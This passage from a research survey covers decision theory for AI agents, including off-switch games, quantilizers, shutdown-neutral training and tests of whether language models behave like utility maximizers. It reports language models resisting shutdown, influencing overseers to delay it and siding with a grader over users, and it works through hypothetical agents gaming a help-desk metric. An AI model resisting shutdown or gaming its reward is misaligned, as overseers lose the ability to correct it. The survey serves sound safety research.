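AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing output partway through. The probabilities of what comes next can then add up to less than 1, because the interaction may end (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what will happen. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation. The different ways of assigning it form a credal set, and the agent values each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

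Whether the end of the interaction is interpreted as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step, while a risky one pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end means death and no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe action. If the end means ignorance about what follows, the agent assumes the worst continuation it considers possible, which still pays 1 per step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk because its worst case leaves out death.

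When the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, the two interpretations give the same values, and Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual value function. Under the ignorance interpretation, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the value of a policy ever more closely from below, which isn't always possible if missing probability means death. But AIXI remains uncomputable. The credal set also covers only the probability that the programs fail to assign, not worlds that no program describes. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

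### Whether a worst-case agent can do anything useful

In a large world, almost any action could conceivably end in disaster. An agent that planned for the worst conceivable outcome would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so critics suspect that worst-case agents are useless. Cohen and Hutter cite some evidence for this from 2003 experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

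The methods in this section consider the worst case only within a limited set of possibilities, and infra-Bayesian agents can learn that a smaller set is enough. Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability that a coin lands heads between 30% and 80%, and another puts it between 45% and 55%. If the coin is fair, both are true. If a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 0.4, an agent with only the first hypothesis will refuse it, because the ticket might be worth only 0.2. Under the second, the ticket is worth at least 0.45, so buying it guarantees an average profit of at least 0.05.

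An agent with low regret against every hypothesis on its list must earn almost 0.05 per ticket in the long run. More generally, Appel and Kosoy say that such an agent will do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows, or better. If the environment isn't hostile and one of the agent's hypotheses captures this, the agent will take advantage of it.

The objection still applies when the agent has no such hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent two levers whose chances of paying could change every round, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of paying, and would have kept doing so even if the first had paid more often for a thousand rounds. This is sensible if an opponent is setting a trap, but wasteful otherwise. A hypothesis that the first lever pays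 at least 60% of the time would have given the agent something to learn.

An agent has to try different actions to learn which hypotheses are true. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm plans for the worst outcome under each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it keeps testing promising actions until the results are worse than it expected. This works because no mistake is permanent in their setting, where every round starts afresh, as every episode does in Appel and Kosoy's. In a world with irreversible mistakes, an agent that learned this way might make one before learning to avoid it.

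Cohen and Hutter's agent is also pessimistic about which hypothesis is true. It can avoid unprecedented disasters because its mentor tries new actions first, but the mentor then has to know which actions are safe. A human mentor can know this when the task is driving a delivery robot. It is much harder for work that no human understands, such as designing a more capable AI system. Even a perfectly cautious agent could also do harm if its reward was wrong.

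## Designing an agent whose objective is incomplete or uncertain

An agent's objective can leave things out, just as its model can. Savage assumed that a person can rank every possible consequence. But designers who write an AI agent's utility function, or train the agent with rewards, have thought about only some of the consequences it could cause. The function either assigns no value to the rest or assigns one that nobody checked.

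### A score that fails on an unfamiliar option

Suppose a company lets an agent run its help desk. The company wants to solve its customers' problems but can't measure that directly, so it has the agent maximize the number of requests it closes.

| Action | Requests closed per day | True value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Answer requests in order of arrival | 50 | 45 |
| Answer the easiest requests first | 60 | 52 |
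| Write a help page for common problems | 70 | 65 |
| Close every request unread | 500 | −200 |

The designers had thought of the first three actions, and the number of closed requests ranks those correctly, so their tests would show no problem. An agent that also considers closing every request unread will do that instead. If the designers forbid it, the agent might send every customer the same useless reply. In a small world, they could check every action before switching the agent on.

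Better search makes the problem worse. Suppose one possible action in 1,000 gets an enormous score through a trick like this. An agent that compares ten randomly chosen actions has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of failure "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control.

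Researchers have proposed agents that ask people what they want, agents that optimize less hard, and agents that don't resist shutdown. Others want to adjust how much risk an agent takes.

### Asking before acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without being sure what she wants. It is considering an action that is worth $U$ to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide. If she knows what she wants, she will allow the action when $U$ is positive and switch the robot off when $U$ is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, and

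$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max\{E[U],\,0\}.$$

This holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never lower than $U$ or 0. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her, deferring is strictly better than either alternative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

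The advantage shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob wouldn't ask if the delay reduced Alice's utility by even 1 unit. An agent that is certain of a person's utility gains nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent will defer only if it expects her never to make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates a person's utilities from her messages. If her rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable its off switch. Sometimes an agent shouldn't defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

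Rob may also get the wrong answer, because he mishears Alice, she lies or she doesn't know what she wants. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\varepsilon$ to the confident Rob, who will therefore book without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%. For the less confident Rob, asking is worth $18-26\varepsilon$, which is better than booking at once up to an error rate of about 31%. Letting Rob disregard Alice's answer doesn't help much. At an error rate of 2%, the confident Rob would book even after she said no, because the booking would still have an expected utility of about 2.8.

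This approach was meant to spare designers from having to write down the right utility function. But they now need the right prior (the starting probabilities for what people want), and Neth thinks that is presumably just as hard. He seems right, because if Rob starts by giving no probability to Alice disliking the hotel, it will interpret every refusal as a mistake, just as the agent in the previous section never discovered that its coin was fair. The stakes could also be much higher than a hotel bill. In another of Russell's examples, an AI agent plans to stop climate change in a way that turns the sky permanently orange, and an agent that was confident about what people want might not ask first.

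Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows too little about what people want can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more options. They also note that in their game the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the off switch. A robot with another source of information, such as her old emails, might disable the switch, read the emails and decide for itself.

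Neth concludes that the cautious agents of the previous section may also not defer, because they may refuse free information. An agent with imprecise credences may do so, as in the earlier example of the coin and the ball, and so may one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Such agents will sometimes defer if they stick to a plan made in advance.

### Choosing at random among the better options

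In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which limits the damage from a wrong utility function by optimizing less hard. Its designers start with a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions a competent employee might take. The agent ranks these actions by its utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

If an action has probability $P(a)$ in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability $Q(a)$, which is $P(a)/q$ if the action is in the top fraction and 0 otherwise. For any kind of harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

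$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)=\frac{E_P[c]}{q}.$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a human manager's decisions at the help desk amounts to closing every request unread, and that each such decision loses the company \$1 million. Imitating the manager has an expected cost of \$1,000 per decision. The harmful actions all score in the top tenth, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ picks one of them 1% of the time, and its expected cost is \$10,000, exactly at the limit. An agent that maximizes the score picks a harmful action every time, which loses the company \$1 million per decision.

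Lowering $q$ raises the average score but also the chance of disaster per decision, to 10% at $q=0.01$ and 100% at $q=0.001$. Demski and Garrabrant warn that designers might keep adjusting such a setting because performance seems to improve, until the agent suddenly fails. Even at $q=0.1$, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is 63%, compared with 10% for the human manager.

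A related method can help when the reward signal is faulty. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) visits every state, then picks one at random from those where it observed a high reward. If it observed a high reward in 100 states and only one of them has a faulty signal, it has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. The method works only if good states greatly outnumber faulty ones.

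Choosing at random doesn't make an agent safe if the distribution is bad. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also cover quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. The protection therefore has to come from the trusted distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where designers would get one. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but it limits what the agent can achieve. If a researcher would think of a given cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ will choose it at most once in 100 million attempts. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

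### Not paying to prevent shutdown

Even if an agent has the wrong goals, people may be able to limit the harm by turning it off. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to press their own shutdown button or stop others from pressing it, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The difficulty comes partly from complete preferences. Suppose an agent with complete preferences makes paperclips and considers a short working life and a long one equally good. Adding one paperclip to either life makes the agent prefer that life, so it will want either to shut down or to stay on.

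Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's situations and actions until shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

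In his example, people want to turn off an agent that cares only about paperclips. If the agent resists, it loses one paperclip and is more likely to be shut down later.

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

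An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time before shutdown, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, and allows it. He defends this rule with the example of an ice cream shop that picks a customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the shop to change the odds.

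The agent chooses at random between different lengths, but this doesn't make it resist half the time. In practice, almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Both rows of the table cover the same two lengths, so the agent has a preference between them. It can also avoid the money pumps for incomplete preferences by making a plan and sticking to it.

The guarantee applies only when resisting shutdown would leave the agent worse off for at least one length of time it might run, and better off for none. An agent that could seize a factory and cut off its human operators in a single act might do so, because the factory would produce more paperclips however long the agent ran. Thornley's proposal is designed to stop an agent from giving up something it values in order to run longer, but it doesn't remove other reasons for taking power.

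### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and a language model. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose between a shorter and a longer episode. It plays the same grid many times, and its reward for a coin falls if it keeps choosing the same length. With the discount of 0.8 used for the language model, the reward is about half as large for a length the agent has chosen three more times than the other. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and does best by choosing at random.

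Cullen and colleagues score agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, $-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l)$. It equals 1 if the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. A later version, a LessWrong post also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds tests on two larger language models.

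| Agent | Measure | Without the special reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agents, two training algorithms | Neutrality | 0 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Grid agents, two training algorithms | Usefulness | 0.67 and 0.64 | 0.74 and 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Influences a human overseer to delay shutdown | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 42% | 23% |

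The fall from 91% to 47% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thornley's theory predicts that the model should never influence the overseer in this test, and 47% is close to chance. The two larger models did better, both ending well below 50%. Delaying shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of the prompts before training and on less than 1% afterwards. Unlike these prompts, the training prompts had no uncertainty about when shutdown would happen. However, Llama-3.1-8B became less likely to delay shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule of avoiding delay. All three language models are small, and none of the tests involved an agent doing long tasks in the real world.

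Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent overlooks the fact that a longer life often lets it do more good. He compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Suppose a game offers one coin at its normal length and 100 coins if the agent presses a button to lengthen it. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, about half of what it could have had, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness.

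Thornley replies to this kind of comparison that the tax dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas his agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but a user who wanted the other 49.5 coins still doesn't get them. The loss should be smaller when the agent can't directly choose how long it lives, because it then plans as if the chances of shutdown at each point were fixed. But if a power cut counts as a shutdown, the agent still won't spend a dollar on a spare battery.

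Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent could likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request, because an urgent request is evidence that continuing would be terrible. He thinks the published arguments don't show that an agent would ignore such a warning before a catastrophe. Experiments partly support him. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When they were told to comply, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply.

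These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. They are less relevant to Thornley's proposal, which he intends as a backup in case an agent doesn't care what people want. Its value depends on whether training can instil neutrality more reliably than good goals. Thornley expects that it can, because trainers can easily observe when an agent shut down, but nobody has yet tested this on advanced agents. A neutral agent might also create other agents that do resist. According to a reply to the LessWrong post's readers, the theory doesn't rule this out, but exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep the others secret in order to avoid an early shutdown.

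### Matching the agent's caution to its user's

A person's objective can be incomplete even if she has put a value on every outcome. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both think the fashionable one is more than twice as good and give themselves a 50% chance of getting in. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant that knew only their probabilities and how much they valued each restaurant would make the same choice for both.

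Buchak's risk-weighted theory can represent the difference between Nate and Kate. Suppose the fashionable restaurant has a utility of 2.4, the mediocre one 1 and going hungry 0. A 50% chance of the fashionable restaurant has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so Nate should take it. If Kate squares the probability of success, the same chance is worth only 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6 to her, so she should book the mediocre restaurant.

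Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways to decide how cautious an agent should be. Designers can treat the agent as a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might, or as a tool whose attitude the developer sets or limits so that it produces good results. A proxy suits a task like choosing a restaurant, but a tool with fixed limits seems better when other people would bear the losses, since they never agreed to the user's gamble.

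Society may also need limits because a single model can act for many people. Suppose a million users' agents each take a gamble with a 1% chance of losing \$1,000. If the gambles are independent, about 10,000 people lose. If they all depend on the same event, there is a 1% chance that everyone loses, for a total of \$1 billion. Each user faces the same risk in both cases, so an agent that perfectly matched its user's attitude to risk would treat the two cases alike.

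Developers could learn a user's attitude to risk by imitating her choices, asking her directly or building a model of her preferences. But people's choices between hypothetical gambles are poor predictors of their choices between real ones. Caution also doesn't correct a wrong utility function. At the help desk, even a very cautious agent would close every request unread, because doing so scores 500 for certain.

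### How the four designs compare

The help desk example shows what each design protects against. An agent that is unsure what the company wants might ask before closing all the requests, if its prior allows that the company might object. A quantilizer would usually do something other than close them all. Thornley's agent would close them all, but it wouldn't give up anything to stop the company from turning it off.

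| Design | What its designers need to know | How it relates to maximizing expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about utility | A prior that includes what people really want, and how often people make mistakes | Maximizes expected utility, averaged over what people might want |
| Quantilizer | A distribution of actions that is safe enough on average | Gets the highest expected utility possible without making any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the trusted distribution |
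| No preference between lengths | When the agent shut down, and whether resisting would cost it anything | Under some further conditions, acts like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when shutdown happens |
| Matched to a risk attitude | The user's real attitude to risk, and who else could lose | Maximizes expected utility only if the attitude is neutral, or if the utilities already include the dislike of risk |

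Any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories, so the last column matters only where it helps predict what the agent will do. The clearest case is Thornley's agent, because treating it as a maximizer with one false belief explains both why it works well at ordinary tasks and why it doesn't buy a spare battery.

None of the designs requires a complete list of consequences, but each relies on something else that designers could get wrong. Neutrality about shutdown requires the least knowledge of human values, since designers need only a clock to measure how long an agent ran, but it also does the least to make the agent's work good.

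Designers can combine some of these ideas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an instruction about shutdown to every option in a game where a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one good to outrank any amount of another, so obeying the instruction could come before every other goal. An agent that followed this ranking strictly would give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in its chance of obeying. Uncertainty about what people want is easier to combine with a limit on optimization. A quantilizer could leave out the rare actions that no competent employee would take and ask about the rest, although it would still need a person who could judge its proposals.

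## Testing whether existing AI systems act like expected utility maximizers

Most AI agents now run on large language models, which developers train to predict text and then reward for good answers and completed tasks. Nobody writes a utility function for these models, but they may still choose as if they had one. Researchers can test this by collecting a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes, fitting a utility function to some of the choices, and checking how well it predicts the rest. They then look for cycles in the model's preferences, offer it lotteries, and repeat the questions with different wording and in a different order.

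### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They described 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on the pairs that seemed most informative.

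A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. When the model compares outcomes $x$ and $y$, the chance that it picks $x$ is then

$$\Pr(\text{picks }x)=F\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

Here $F(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

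In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair. The larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

These questions can't show whether a model's preferences are complete, because the model has to answer "A" or "B". When they had no firm preference, GPT-4o often chose A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B, whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average over both orders, which makes the utilities fit better. But the model might have a gap in its preferences. Adding \$10 to one option would help distinguish a gap from indifference, because only an indifferent agent would then have to choose the improved option.

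### Offering lotteries

An expected utility maximizer values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. An agent can rank 500 guaranteed outcomes perfectly and still fail to do this. If the fitted utilities of \$0 and \$100 are 0 and 2, for example, a lottery with an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between a lottery's fitted utility and this weighted average shrank as models became more capable.

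The same was true when the models had to work out the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for the possible candidates. For these lotteries, the gap between a lottery's utility and that average correlated at −0.68 with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam.

However, the fitted utilities depend on how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, which may have little to do with how it values risk. A consistent maximizer would always choose the better of two certain outcomes. From its choices, we could rank \$50 between \$0 and \$100 but could not tell whether the utility of \$50 was 1 or 1.9. The maximizer could therefore fail this test while obeying every axiom. A cleaner test would offer the model two lotteries that share a prize, then change that prize in both and check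 whether the model's choice reverses, as Savage's did when Allais questioned him.

### Changing the wording

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with other phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated, but utilities can stay correlated even when their sizes change a lot. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. A critic who reran the released code got a rate of about 6 to 1 with the original question, but only 1.4 to 1 when the question also said what would happen to the people in the option not chosen.

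The two results may be consistent. The original question was which state of the world the model would prefer, and the news that some people have been saved doesn't imply that others will die. The longer question describes different consequences, much as Savage redescribed the bathing suit and the tennis racket. But the critic's result shows that the first exchange rate is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do if it had to choose whom to save.

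Models' choices can also change when a question is reworded or its options are reordered without altering the consequences. Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, shifted models' economic choices by presenting a decision as a currency exchange instead of an allocation of resources. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that, in tests of 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options, listing the short-term option second instead of first could change the answer. For Claude models, this effect was largest at horizons of 20 to 50 years.

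Another test is whether a model's prices are consistent. If a model prices one hotel room at \$150 and another at \$120, then \$30 should be its price for swapping the better room for the worse one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this kind of test to models that judge offers using a person's description of her preferences, and reports that the models' judgments are inconsistent.

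### One ranking or several

Inconsistent answers could come from random noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

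If an AI system prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, many noise models imply that it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. The AI systems broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

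A cycle like that is strong evidence against a single ranking. Milder violations are weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' model, because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The model then predicts that the AI system will choose A over B 99% of the time but A over C only 74% of the time, even though C has the lowest mean.

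Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. If it is equally likely to use the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. These preferences form a cycle, as they did for the agent with three criteria for servers. Predictions of new choices were usually at least as accurate with up to five rankings as with one, and they improved most for the half-lives and the car dilemmas.

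Some of these rankings seem to reflect confusion about facts rather than conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the nineteenth largest US city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the one it used most. But having several rankings isn't inevitable, since Gemma 4 31B used only one for everything except jokes.

More capable models may also be more unified. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same unambiguous question several times. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made each model begin the task it had chosen. When the models chose which questions to answer, preference cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. For professional tasks, the trend was no longer statistically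 significant after they excluded models that strongly favoured the option in one position. Wang and colleagues count this position bias as incoherence, whereas Mazeika and colleagues average it out.

### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

People usually work harder to bring about outcomes they value. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so this part of the earlier work replicated well.

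The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was selected as the best. Other models judged pairs of texts without being told which prompt had produced each one.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
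| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since they did when urged to make an effort. They also didn't ignore the sponsor, since their work got worse when the outcome was harmful. They may have doubted that the money would be paid. Even so, a ranking that predicts 94% of forced choices can be useless for predicting how well a model will do its work.

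Wang and colleagues' models did show preferences about the work itself. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. An agent could have stable preferences about tasks like these without caring much about what happens in the rest of the world.

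### Probability judgments and decisions

Expected utility also requires consistent probabilities. GPT-4's probability judgments broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's errors, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Newer models do better on simple tests. For example, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. In the English-language tests of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. However, all five failed 28% to 33% of the time on a "dose-response" test, where probabilities should move steadily in one direction as a factor grows stronger.

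Another rule is that the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. If a patient has a 50% chance of being a smoker, and the risk of a disease is 30% for smokers and 10% for others, the patient's risk is 20%. An agent that said 26% would pay up to 26 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if the patient is ill, although its other probabilities imply that the ticket is worth 20 cents. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models against this rule and finds that the most and least coherent differed by a factor of about 4.5. The persistent errors were specific to individual questions, and longer reasoning didn't explain them.

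An agent can give consistent probabilities and still ignore them when it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to either diagnose the patient or defer. They used 200 cases from each of four medical problems and repeated each case five times.

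If a model's stated probability captures all its information about a patient's illness, its decision should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% risk of illness, then diagnoses a third of them as ill. If 40% of that third are ill, compared with 25% of the others, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such information for every model and problem. On average, knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

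Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated risk rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and medical problem, and only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever clearly broke the pattern. They point out that a model could pass both tests and still be misreporting its beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger evidence that capable models act on something like a belief. In each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and predicting social science experiments), the researchers asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases. Some questions asked for a probability, some offered bets and some specified how bad each kind of mistake would be. For instance, if missing a disease is twice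 as bad as a false alarm, a model should recommend a test when the risk is above one third. A single number per case, which the researchers interpreted as the model's credence, predicted the most capable models' answers well and weaker models' answers much less well.

This supports the belief half of expected utility theory more than the utility half. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis let each question have its own threshold for action, so a model could follow a steady belief while misunderstanding the stakes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin and colleagues estimated the trade-off between errors that best explained each model's diagnoses. For instance, a model that treats a missed disease as nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness when the risk is above 10%. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some trade-off,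 but all of them struggled to describe it accurately or to adopt a different one on request.

### Bets with unknown odds

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and a draw from an urn with unknown odds. Most of the models almost always took the known gamble, far more often than people typically do. The models included small open ones such as Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. Steering Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B towards sadness with one of the paper's methods weakened their preference for known odds.

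Taking the known gamble doesn't in itself violate Savage's axioms. A model may assign a low probability to drawing a winning ball from the unknown urn, or it may be indifferent and have a habit of choosing the familiar option. A stricter test would offer a choice between a known 45% chance of winning and a bet on black from the unknown urn, and then a choice between the same known chance and a bet on white. A model that took the known chance both times would need a credence of at most 45% in each colour. These add up to at most 90%, but one of the colours is certain to come up, so no single probability assignment fits both choices.

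Even a clear violation would be hard to interpret, because models' training data includes discussions of Ellsberg's problem, and they may be repeating the usual human answer. Humans are also not uniformly averse to unknown odds. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility under unknown odds as under known ones.

### Does training produce reward-seekers?

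A model that chose whatever it expected to score best would have a simple goal, even if its other preferences were inconsistent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., July 2026) describes a test for this goal. Suppose a model learns that its grader likes a particular programming style and starts to use it. It may want a higher score, or it may assume that the user likes the style too. The researchers separated these explanations by teaching a model that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They instilled these beliefs by training the model on invented documents rather than stating them in a suspicious-looking prompt.

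They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is good evidence about which direction that training pushed the model, though extra training can have side effects. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* reports that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often contradict themselves, so experimenters need to check that an implanted belief is stable.

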